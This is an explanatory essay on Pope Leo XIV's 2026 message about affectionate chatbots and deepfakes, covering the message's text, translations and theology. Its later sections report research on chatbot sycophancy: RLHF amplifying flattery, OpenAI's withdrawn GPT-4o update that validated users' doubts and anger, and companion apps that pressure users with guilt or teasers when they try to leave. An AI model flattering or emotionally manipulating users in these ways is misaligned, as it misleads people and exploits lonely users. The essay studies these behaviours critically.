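# Pope Leo XIV's 2026 message on affectionate chatbots, deepfakes and human communication

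## What the message is and what it says

*Preserving Human Voices and Faces* is a message that Pope Leo XIV published on 24 January 2026 for the 60th World Day of Social Communications, the Catholic Church's annual day on the media. It is about two thousand words long. Its subject is artificial intelligence (AI), especially AI that imitates people: chatbots that sound fond of their users, and software that copies a real person's face or voice. Leo also writes about social media feeds, false statements that AI systems present as fact, and the few companies that control the technology. He asks companies, lawmakers, journalists, teachers and ordinary users to take responsibility for what AI does, but he does not ask anyone to stop building it.

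### The World Day and its messages

World Communications Day goes back to the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met in Rome between 1962 and 1965. In the decree *Inter Mirifica* (1963), the council welcomed the press, cinema, radio and television, but warned that a medium's influence can be so great that unprepared people "can scarcely become aware of it". The bishops called for a day each year, in every diocese, on which Catholics would learn their responsibilities toward the media, pray, and give money for the Church's media work. It is the only worldwide celebration the council asked for, according to the information sheet *World Communications Day INFO* (2025).

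Catholics first observed World Communications Day on 7 May 1967, according to the Diocese of Kilmore (2018) in Ireland. Glatz (2025) recalls in *World Communications Day 2025* that the popes' early messages dealt with television, cinema, video and audio cassettes. Each pope since has used the occasion to weigh the dangers of new media against their uses. Most countries celebrate the day on the Sunday before Pentecost. The Vatican announces the theme on 29 September, the feast of the archangels Michael, Raphael and Gabriel, patrons of radio workers. It usually publishes the message around 24 January, the feast of Saint Francis de Sales, patron of writers and journalists. That gives bishops' conferences and diocesan offices almost four months to prepare material for their celebrations.

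A World Day message carries less weight than an encyclical, which is one of the most solemn letters a pope writes and sets out the Church's teaching on a large question at length. The best-known encyclical relevant here is *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of the working classes, which many Catholics credit with laying out the framework of the Church's modern social teaching. A World Day message is short and annual, and the pope writes it mainly to apply existing teaching to a theme. It defines no doctrine and makes no church law. Much of Leo XIV's message is also factual, about what social media feeds reward or how well chatbots persuade. A papal text of any rank has no special authority on such claims, which have to be judged on the evidence.

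Leo has nonetheless built on the message. In an address that the Vatican (2026) published on 22 May, he referred to it when describing the damage that follows "when chatbots and other technologies exploit our need for human relationships". Three days later he released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on AI and the human person.

### Leo XIV and AI before the message

Leo XIV, born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago, is a member of the Augustinian order. He earned a mathematics degree at Villanova University in 1977, according to the timeline in the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Pope Leo XIV*. He spent many years as a missionary in South America and then headed the Vatican department for bishops, according to L'Osservatore Romano's *Biography of His Holiness Leo XIV* (2025). The cardinals elected him on 8 May 2025, making him the first pope from the United States.

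Within two days of his election, Leo XIV (2025), in *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, said he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had addressed "the social question in the context of the first great industrial revolution". He said the Church now faced another industrial revolution and developments in AI that raised new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". Crux put this explanation in its headline, *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence* (2025).

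Two days later he spoke to the reporters who had covered his election. In *Meeting with Media Representatives in Rome for the Conclave*, Leo XIV (2025) said that AI has "immense potential" and requires responsibility and discernment. He said this responsibility falls on everyone "in proportion to his or her age and role in society", an idea he developed at length the following January.

In June 2025 an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) described AI as one of the priorities of Leo's new pontificate. It reported on his message to a conference on AI and ethics, in which he worried about children's intellectual and neurological development. Guzik reports in *Pope Leo gives programmatic message on AI in first World Communications Day message* that in November Leo wrote to the Builders AI Forum, a conference in Rome, that work on AI "cannot be confined to research labs or investment portfolios".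 Guzik also reports that Leo met that month with Megan Garcia, an American mother who had sued an AI company after her son's death.

He had by then chosen the theme for the World Day. The Dicastery for Communication, a Vatican department, published it with a short explanation on 29 September 2025 in *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025). The dicastery's officials had their own reason to think about copied faces and voices, because they had been warning the public about AI-made videos of the new pope since two weeks after his election, as Wooden (2025) reports in *Pope's communications day theme focuses on using media responsibly*.

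The September note already contained much of the January message. In it, the dicastery listed misleading content, bias, simulated voices and faces, invasions of privacy, weakened critical thinking and monopolised control. It also called for schools to teach media and AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use and question these systems. The dicastery did not mention people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots or what lawmakers should do about it. Leo added both in the full text, including the passage on "affectionate" chatbots that CNN led with.

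The Church observed the day itself on 17 May 2026. Watkins reports in *His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* that at the midday prayer that Sunday, Leo encouraged Catholics to promote forms of communication that respect the truth of the human person.

### The software that Leo writes about

Leo writes about algorithms, chatbots and large language models without explaining them, and he moves quickly between two kinds of software that work quite differently.

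A recommendation algorithm chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees, and in what order, from those that people or other programs have already made. When someone opens a social media app, the algorithm estimates how likely that person is to click on, reply to, share or keep watching each item. It combines these estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the feed. Platforms call clicking, replying, sharing and watching "engagement", and they try to increase it because they can sell more advertising when people spend more time in the app.

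A large language model (LLM) produces new text. Developers first train it on very large amounts of writing to predict how a passage continues. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, which may be a word or part of a word. To generate an answer, the software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the passage, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A model with only this training continues the text it is given, so developers train it further, with examples of good answers and ratings of its replies, until it responds usefully to questions and requests.

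A chatbot is a program that converses with people, today usually using an LLM. At each turn, the software sends the model the conversation so far along with the user's new message, so a reply can refer to something the user mentioned ten minutes earlier. Some chatbots also store notes from earlier conversations and add them to the text the model receives.

### The text in order

The message has an untitled opening and three parts with headings. Leo begins with the Greek and Latin words for a person. The Greek *prósōpon* means "face", and he derives the Latin *persona* from a verb for sounding through, which evokes a voice. He writes that faces and voices are sacred because God made human beings in his own image and wanted them as partners in conversation. He argues that AI systems, by simulating voices, faces, wisdom, empathy and friendship, intrude on "the deepest level of communication,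 that of human relationships". Leo therefore calls the challenge "not technological, but anthropological", meaning that it concerns what human beings are and how they live with one another.

The first part, "Do not renounce your ability to think", begins with social media. Leo argues that algorithms that maximise engagement reward quick emotion, penalise the slower work of understanding, and sort people into bubbles of easy agreement and easy outrage. He says people make this worse when they rely on AI as an all-knowing friend or an oracle, and that those who let machines think for them may lose cognitive, emotional and communication skills over time. He also fears that AI-made texts, music and videos will dismantle much of the creative industry while human masterpieces become "mere training grounds for machines". He writes that people who hand over their imagination bury the talents God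 gave them, an image from a parable of Jesus.

The second part, "To be or to pretend to be: simulating relationships and reality", contains most of the claims about chatbots. Leo writes that it is getting harder to know whether one is dealing with a person or a bot, and that chatbots built on LLMs are proving "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion". He says they simulate a relationship by imitating feelings, and can become "hidden architects of our emotional states" because they are excessively "affectionate" and always available. In his view, people who replace friends with such systems surround themselves with mirrors and lose the chance to meet someone different from themselves. Leo then turns to bias in AI models, fabricated realities that use people's faces and voices, and systems that present statistical probability as knowledge. He expects disinformation and mistrust to grow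 because fewer reporters are gathering and checking facts on the scene.

In the last part, "A possible alliance", Leo writes that a handful of companies hold the power behind the technology, and he identifies them through *Time* magazine's choice of the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year for 2025. He wants to guide innovation rather than stop it, and he bases the alliance between people and their tools on responsibility, cooperation and education. Responsibility depends on one's role. Heads of platforms should weigh the common good as well as profit, developers should be open about how they design and moderate their models, and lawmakers can protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots. Media companies should label AI-made content and protect the work of journalists and other authors. Leo calls on all sectors to cooperate because none can manage this alone. He also asks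 for media, information and AI literacy in schools at every level, and for older and marginalised people.

### The Italian original and the English versions

The Vatican's press office issued Leo's message on 24 January in a bulletin, *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026). The bulletin marks the Italian text as the original and includes translations into French, English, German and Polish. The Vatican's site now has eleven versions, including versions in Arabic, Croatian and Chinese in two scripts.

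English quotations from the message vary because press outlets have used different translations. The Vatican has not revised its own. The English text in its bulletin matches the one now on its site, including a slip in which Leo invites developers to practise "socially responsibility". The *National Catholic Register*, in *Pope Leo: Digital Innovation Cannot Be at the Expense of Human Dignity*, printed a complete text that, according to its editor's note, was translated from the Polish version, itself a translation. It titles the last part "A Possible Covenant", a much more biblical word than the Vatican's "alliance". The Catholic outlet Exaudi ran a different complete English text as *World Communications Day* (2026). The quotations in Guzik's story for OSV News follow neither the *Register*'s text nor Exaudi's, and Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings,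 not AI, pope says* (2026) has its own wording in places.

Most of these differences are stylistic, but some change the meaning, including several in the Vatican's own translations. In one Italian heading, Leo advises readers to keep thinking for themselves, but in the French version he advises them not to give up their convictions. The official English is milder than the Italian in a few places where Leo criticises AI systems or makes demands of the people who build them. It also omits the Italian word for "made" from the sentence about affectionate chatbots, which removes the suggestion that somebody gave them this manner. Lamb, reporting for CNN, kept the word.

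## Why the message begins with faces and voices

Leo does not mention AI until his fourth paragraph. He first writes about faces, voices and God, because that is where he finds his reason for thinking that imitation matters. In brief, the steps of Leo XIV's opening argument are:

1. A face and a voice reveal one unrepeatable person, and people meet each other through them.
2. Faces and voices are sacred, because they come from God.
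3. AI simulates them, along with consciousness, empathy and friendship.
4. People relate to one another through these same things, so AI reaches into human relationships.
5. The challenge is therefore "not technological, but anthropological", and people who protect faces and voices are protecting themselves.

Leo supports the first step with the history of two words. He bases the second on the Bible and on Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop and theologian.

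### The Greek and Latin words for a person

Leo's history of the Greek word *prósōpon* is sound. In *Begriffsklärung*, Sven Günther (2025), a historian of antiquity, traces it to older elements meaning "what lies opposite another's sight", which is very close to Leo's explanation. *Masque antique*, in the Dictionnaire des théâtres du monde, similarly describes the *prósōpon* as the means of a relationship that people form by exchanging looks. Leo compresses the chronology, though, when he writes that the ancient Greeks used this word to define the human person. In Homer it means a face. Greek writers used it for a theatre mask only from the fourth century BC, and for a whole person only in the Hellenistic period, after Alexander the Great. Christian theologians later applied it to the three persons of the Trinity.

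The Latin etymology is probably wrong. It goes back to Gavius Bassus, a grammarian of the early Roman Empire, and survives because Aulus Gellius quoted it with delight in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927). Bassus observed that an actor's mask encloses the head and leaves the voice only one narrow way out, which makes the sound clearer and more resonant. He concluded that the mask, *persona*, got its name from *personare*, to sound through. One difficulty is that *persona* has a long o and *personare* a short one, so Bassus had to add that the o grew longer when the word was formed.

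According to Günther, scholars generally reject this derivation and now favour one from Etruscan, a language of pre-Roman Italy. Two pictures in the Tomb of the Augurs at Tarquinia show a figure in a bearded leather mask, with the word *phersu* written beside it. If *-na* is an Etruscan possessive ending, as many linguists now think, *persona* originally meant the thing belonging to the *phersu*, his mask. This is also a reconstruction, and linguists have disagreed about the ending since Franz Altheim suggested in 1929 that the word meant "little *phersu*". Others have tried to derive *persona* from *prósōpon* itself, but they could not explain how the third syllable disappeared.

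Some Catholic writers already accept the Etruscan theory. A French theological study, *La notion chrétienne de personne* (2017), calls the origin of *persona* extremely obscure and disputed, and treats *phersu* as the most likely source. The essay *Reconstructing the Person* in Crisis Magazine also starts from the Etruscan mask but keeps the connection with speech, because Roman actors spoke through masks. In *Personne et Personnage*, the philosopher Martine de Gaudemar (2018) thinks Romans must have heard *persona* as a pun on *personare*, because a mask did make the voice carry. Leo could therefore have kept the association with sound and dropped the derivation.

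The doubtful history of *persona* does not weaken Leo's argument, because people recognise each other by face and voice whatever speakers once associated with the word. But the history suits him less well than he implies. On both accounts *persona* first meant a mask, which hides one face behind another. Bassus was interested in how well a voice carries, and Leo added the "unmistakable sound of someone's voice" himself. *Personne et droit dans le monde romain* traces how Romans came to the modern meaning, from the mask to the character, then to the role of a man in authority, and then to any human being involved in a legal case. Philosophers later used the word for what is distinctive of human beings.

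### What Gregory of Nyssa wrote about the face

Leo's only footnote cites Gregory of Nyssa's *On the Making of Man* for the idea that God imprinted a reflection of his love on the human face. The English version of the quotation says God makes love "our feature", which may obscure the connection to faces. The Greek noun is *prósōpon*, the same word Leo opens with. A more literal translation would be that the maker of our nature has made love our face too.

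Gregory of Nyssa uses "face" as a figure of speech for what makes a human being recognisable as God's image, including love. At the start of the same chapter, he compares God to a painter who copies a human form onto a panel. The colours are virtues such as purity and freedom from passion, and Gregory expressly excludes red, white and the black used for eyebrows and eyes. God has no shape, so a likeness to him cannot be one of shape. In the cited passage, Gregory also finds the likeness in "word and understanding", in sight and hearing, and in a mind that searches things out.

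This supports Leo's theology better than it supports a special concern for physical faces. The footnote also leaves out a tension between the two writers. Leo calls the reflection of God's love "indelible", but Gregory writes, in the sentence after the one Leo quotes, that if love is absent "the whole stamp of the likeness is transformed". The two claims can be reconciled if people keep the capacity for love even when they fail to use it, but Leo does not discuss the point.

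### The "biochemical algorithms"

Immediately after the reference to Gregory, the Vatican's Italian original denies that we are a species made of "biochemical algorithms, defined in advance". The French, German and Portuguese versions also have "algorithms", but the English has "predefined biochemical formulas". An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs, which is also what a computer program carries out. Because "formulas" suggests a recipe instead, English readers miss the comparison between people and software.

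Leo rejects a view that goes roughly as follows. An animal takes in information, such as the sight of a predator. Chemical processes in its nerves and glands compute a response, which the animal feels as fear. Evolution selected the processes that kept animals alive. If that is all a feeling is, a person and a computer differ in their materials and the details of their programs, and a machine might one day have real feelings.

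Leo does not name anyone who holds this view, but the historian Yuval Noah Harari has put it in nearly the same words. *Are We Algorithms*, a critical essay on his book *Homo Deus*, quotes him as writing that "organisms are algorithms" and that feelings are "biochemical algorithms". Leo may not have had Harari in mind, since the idea is common well beyond Harari's books. In HuffPost's *Algorithmic Human Life*, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio complained that people in AI, biology and even neuroscience were "inebriated" with it. Damasio accepts that algorithms and codes play a large part in how organisms assemble themselves and communicate. He denies that they fully explain organisms, so one can agree with Leo here on scientific grounds alone.

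Leo's wording makes the view that people are algorithms easier to reject than it should be. Someone can hold that view without thinking that people are defined in advance, because some algorithms change with experience, and nobody writes an LLM's answers beforehand. Leo claims that each person has a vocation that emerges from life and shows itself in communication with others. A defender of the algorithmic view could accept much of that as a description of how people develop. They would still disagree with Leo about whether a complete account of the chemistry would leave anything out. Leo asserts that it would, but he does not argue for it. Most of his later warnings do not depend on the answer. For example, a chatbot that expresses affection it does not have can mislead a lonely person whether or not chemistry fully explains people.

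### How much of the argument survives without God

A reader who does not believe in God can accept that faces and voices identify people and that AI imitates them, but will find it harder to accept Leo's claim that these facts create a duty. Uniqueness alone does not create one, since fingerprints are also unique and nobody calls them sacred.

One reply is that human beings have a special worth that requires no religious explanation. *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, an essay on Leo's encyclical published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, takes this view. It welcomes the pope as an ally and observes that a dead human being is "a very powerful presence", while a robot that has stopped working is rubbish. The example is a good one because a dead person can no longer do anything, so our respect cannot be a reward for ability. But it is evidence of how people regard each other,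 and a sceptic could still ask whether they are right to.

A different reply starts from how people recognise one another. De Gaudemar recounts a debate that Leibniz staged with John Locke about a visitor from the moon who looks nothing like a human being but can hold a conversation. Leibniz would count the visitor as a person if it showed reason in speaking to others. In doubtful cases he wanted to combine the available clues and act cautiously, for instance by baptising a creature with the words "if you are a man". If faces, voices and conversation are clues of this kind, they are useful only as long as few things other than people produce them. Once software can easily produce them all, each becomes weaker evidence of a person, even for people who never use the software. Leibniz did not draw this conclusion, but it gives a non-believer most of the argument for Leo's fourth step.

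It also creates a problem, because a chatbot can hold a conversation too. De Gaudemar concludes that dialogue and a place in the world of language make someone a person, and she wants to include any being capable of conversation, whatever its shape. She dated her essay 2015, well before today's chatbots, but taken literally, her test would count many of them as persons. Her essay could support a narrower test, since she also ties each person to a single living body and discusses sensitivity and a minimal degree of consciousness as possible requirements. Leo avoids the question by describing what AI does as simulation from the start. That word would be wrong if an AI system had real feelings, so his third step contains a claim about machine minds that he does not defend in this message.

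Leo's theology does have one advantage over tests of ability. For him, worth comes from God's having called each person to life, so no illness or superior machine can change it. According to Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us*, an essay on the encyclical, AI could have a greater claim to dignity than people if human worth rested on intelligence alone. Locke made personhood depend on consciousness and memory, and de Gaudemar objects that this excludes people who no longer remember who they are.

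Leo himself does not offer a secular version. In May, Leo XIV (2026) repeated the phrase "not technological, but anthropological" in *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”* and said that people can recover the truth about humanity only by contemplating Christ. He added that truly preserving anyone's face and voice must involve an encounter with Christ. This is a much stronger condition than anything he asked of companies and lawmakers in January, since they can respect consent or clearly mark AI-made content for their own reasons.

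The phrase oversimplifies, because several of Leo's requests are partly technical, including the labels and the openness about how developers design and moderate their models. A reasonable reading is that engineers cannot decide by themselves which parts of human life people should keep for one another.

### Text, sign language and synthetic voices

Leo writes that faces and voices are the defining elements of "every encounter with others". Read literally, this is false, because deaf people converse in sign language, blind people know their friends without seeing them, and two people can become close by letter. Some people who have lost the ability to speak use a computer-generated voice, and treating that voice as an intrusion on human relationships would be perverse.

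The best defence is that Leo himself uses "face" and "voice" figuratively. He writes that "we too have heard and seen" God's Word in the voice and face of Jesus, although nobody alive has heard Jesus speak and most Christians know the prophets' "voices" from a printed page. Gregory's face made of love also supports the wider reading, as does the standard definition of a person in Latin theology, from the sixth-century philosopher Boethius: an individual substance of a rational nature. That definition requires neither a face nor a voice, even though Boethius repeated the derivation from *personare*.

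Philosophers have looked for something more basic than speech. De Gaudemar borrows an example from Vincent Descombes, in which someone in distress waves for help without calling out and a stranger understands. The stranger responds to being addressed, and a person can address someone with a gesture or a typed sentence as well as aloud. On this reading, a synthetic voice raises no difficulty when a person chooses the words, because it lets that person be heard, as Bassus thought a mask did. Leo's objection applies when the voice suggests a friend who isn't there. The message would have been better if it had stated this distinction, since a lawmaker who took "preserving voices" literally could end up restricting a useful aid.

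### Imitation that deceives nobody

Simulating a face is not wrong in itself. Artists have done it for thousands of years, and Gregory described God as a portrait painter. Leo also grants that giving software a human manner can be entertaining, though he adds that it is deceptive.

Deception is only one of his objections. He also condemns the way deepfakes violate people's privacy and intimacy "without their consent". This objection applies even to a sexual image of a real woman that is clearly labelled as fake. The image deceives no one, but its maker has still wronged her by using her face in a way she never agreed to. This objection doesn't depend on theology, and it is probably the most widely acceptable part of his case.

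Invented characters are a harder case for Leo's argument. If an adult chats with a companion that has an invented face, and knows it is software, nobody's likeness has been taken and the user holds no false belief. Leo could reply that people can respond emotionally to things they know are not real, since they cry at films and may respond to a fond tone as though there were fondness behind it. He could add that chatting with companions may crowd out other people, which is his worry about a "world of mirrors". Both replies depend on how such companions affect their users. If the companions turned out to do no harm, the sacredness of real faces would give a non-believer no reason to object to an invented one.

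## How chatbots come to sound affectionate

Leo's sentence about affectionate chatbots has a different meaning in Italian than in English. In the Vatican's Italian original, he warns about chatbots "resi eccessivamente 'affettuosi'", or made excessively affectionate. The French "rendus" also means "made". The official English is "Because chatbots are excessively 'affectionate'", as if this were true of all chatbots.

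The English claim is false as it stands, because chatbots differ widely in manner. The Italian claim is narrower and allows for a different remedy. People could only avoid or learn to resist chatbots that were affectionate by nature, but if developers make them affectionate, developers can also make them less so. Leo therefore has good reason to ask developers, later in the message, to be open about their design principles. The Italian wording leaves open whether developers intended the excess or caused it by accident.

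Researchers have mostly studied warmth and sycophancy, and have rarely measured affection itself. Warmth is a friendly and caring manner, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A person can be warm without being sycophantic, as when a kind doctor gives a patient unwelcome news, but in chatbots the two often go together, partly because of how developers train the models.

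### Learning a friendly manner from people

The writing that LLMs learn from includes love letters, novels, condolences and threads in which strangers comfort one another. An LLM can therefore continue a conversation fondly or rudely without special programming. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suspect that models also learn from this writing to pair kind words with too much agreement. People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies, so a model that learns to produce more of one may produce more of the other.

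Developers deliberately give chatbots some of their warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", that Anthropic wants its models to keep a "warm relationship" with users, and that Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance. Excessive warmth can come from a later stage of training, in which people judge the chatbot's answers and their slight preference for warmth becomes a strong habit in the chatbot.

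### How a small preference grows

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them with several "reward signals", and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Many developers get one of these signals from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. People cannot judge millions of answers, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the widely used Bradley-Terry formula predicts how often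 people will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give an even chance. Read in the other direction, the formula turns choices into scores. If a share p of people prefer A, then a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)). In the ideal case, training then changes the model's probabilities as follows:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

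Suppose people show a chatbot their mediocre poems. Initially, the model gushes 20% of the time and gives a measured opinion the other 80%. Raters prefer the gushing answer in 55 comparisons out of 100, so its score is higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the 20-to-80 odds of gushing by e^(0.2β).

| Training pressure (β) | Odds of gushing multiplied by | Share of gushing answers |
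|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 20 | 55 | 93% |

Training keeps pushing the model towards whichever answer scores higher, however slight the difference. When that pressure is strong, the model gushes nearly every time, even though the raters were split 55–45.

The effect also depends on how often the model gushed before training. A model that gushed only 1% of the time would reach about 3% at a pressure of 5. Strong dislike in a few pairs can also reverse the effect. Suppose 55% of raters favour the gushing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% favour it in the tenth. The average score difference is then negative, and mild training makes the model gush less.

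### How much raters favour agreement

The evidence suggests that people modestly prefer answers that match their beliefs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined a set of human comparisons from Anthropic and described each pair of answers by 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although they also favoured truthful answers.

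In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since graded the answers in Anthropic's data and two other collections. In Anthropic's data, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, a little more than in the example of the poems. In Community Alignment, a collection with raters from five countries, people chose it only about 52% of the time.

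Much of this preference is harmless, because raters often favoured agreement when the user was right. The collections differed most on wrong claims about morals and relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, the more agreeable answer led by 23 percentage points on such claims. In Community Alignment, it was slightly behind. A developer's choice of raters can therefore make a chatbot more or less flattering.

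Shapira and colleagues tested finished reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring reply from a batch, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore also make a model more honest on questions where the scores favour correction.

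Developers increasingly use other AI models as judges, which can introduce the problem even when no human rates the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the researchers had not mentioned agreement in their request. A small Llama model trained under 20 such rules, one at a time, wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% under rules that favoured the opposite qualities. The difference is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to produce it.

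### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

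OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had designed ChatGPT's personality to be supportive and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. In a longer account on 2 May, it said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, including one to how the model used memory, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

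OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The update's other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because of the users' reaction. Outsiders cannot check the training records, and a company has an interest in describing its mistake as an accident. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its own testers is easier to believe, because it makes the company look bad.

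### What happens when researchers train for warmth

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode cannot show what warmth does by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute isolated its effect in an experiment. They instructed GPT-4o to make the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then compared each model's warm and original versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

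The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's example, a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat gets sympathy from a warm model, followed by confirmation that the Earth is flat.

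The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Errors stayed about the same or fell, so the extra training alone did not cause the warm models' increase in errors. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could easily miss the change.

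The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, and a model that learns to validate people will probably validate some of their mistakes. This explains part of the result, but not the additional errors on medical questions where the user offered no opinion. A bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2024. Companies with more elaborate training may be able to make models both warm and accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every method of adding warmth reduces accuracy.

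### Personas, memory and constant availability

A company can change a chatbot's manner without retraining it by writing a persona into the system prompt, which may include a name, a life story and an affectionate way of talking. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes companion apps that add human-like avatars and personality traits that users can adjust. When Ibrahim and colleagues used system prompts to tell three models to be warm, accuracy again tended to fall, though less consistently than after training.

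Memory can make a chatbot sound more personal. A chatbot with stored notes can ask how yesterday's job interview went, which from a friend would be a sign of care. Memory can also make a chatbot more compliant. In a Meta experiment on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. The rate at which models wrongly agreed with the user rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation between the profile and the question weakened the effect. In 2025 OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Meta experiment provides some evidence of a broader effect, although real users' stored notes are messier than these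 profiles.

Leo also mentions that chatbots are "always present and accessible". This is because the company has spare computing capacity at all hours and the program has no job, family or need for sleep, not because of training. A friend who always replied within seconds would be showing unusual devotion, so a user may see a chatbot's constant availability as affection.

### When the user says goodbye

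Companion chatbots also produce messages that pressure users to stay when they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies from each of six apps to users saying goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of them checked each reply for pressure to stay, such as guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or a character who grabs the user's arm.

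Such pressure appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a mental wellness app, had none. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

To test whether the messages work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a neutral reply sent an average of 0.23 messages after the goodbye and left within 16 seconds. Those who got a teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Messages that used guilt or coercion also kept people longer, but not by as much. Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, and anger led people to answer the pushier messages. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters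 of the participants repeated that they wanted to go.

A minute and a half is not much, and the experiment did not test whether anyone came back the next day. Needy messages may even drive customers away. In a separate experiment, people who read the coercive reply rated their intention to quit such an app at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 among those who read a neutral one. The teaser did not raise that intention, so a company could use it with little risk to its reputation.

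### How recent models compare

The Meta study also tested the 14 models without any profile, using 3,298 messages written to invite wrong agreement. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, all older than the leading models of December 2026. The models wrongly agreed between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, with some of the Claude models near the bottom of that range. On average, they gave in 34% of the time to users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time to users who seemed open to it. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the messages were meant to be difficult. The spread between models is more informative. A chatbot's readiness to please varies greatly with how its developer built it, which fits Leo's Italian text much better than the English.

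After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, refine its training and system prompts, and block launches over personality problems even when trial users liked the model. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, by just enough to stop training from making such answers more common. Software would have to recognise agreement reliably, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the human comparisons and withholding user profiles when a question calls for factual correction. Ibrahim and colleagues would add examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists.

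### Profit, accident or demand

Companies openly train chatbots to be warm, but the excessive warmth of GPT-4o looks more like an accident. OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though trial users had liked it. This suggests that the company cared about more than engagement, though fear of bad publicity could also explain the decision. Commercial pressure may still have played a part, because OpenAI had treated users' approval as a reason to launch, and pleasing users also keeps them as customers.

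Users do want some of this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people rated sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again. But a quick rating measures what pleases someone at that moment, and a person who likes each flattering answer may still not want a companion that flatters them. The people who stayed after saying goodbye are a clearer example of engagement that doesn't reflect what users want, since they talked for longer without enjoying it more.

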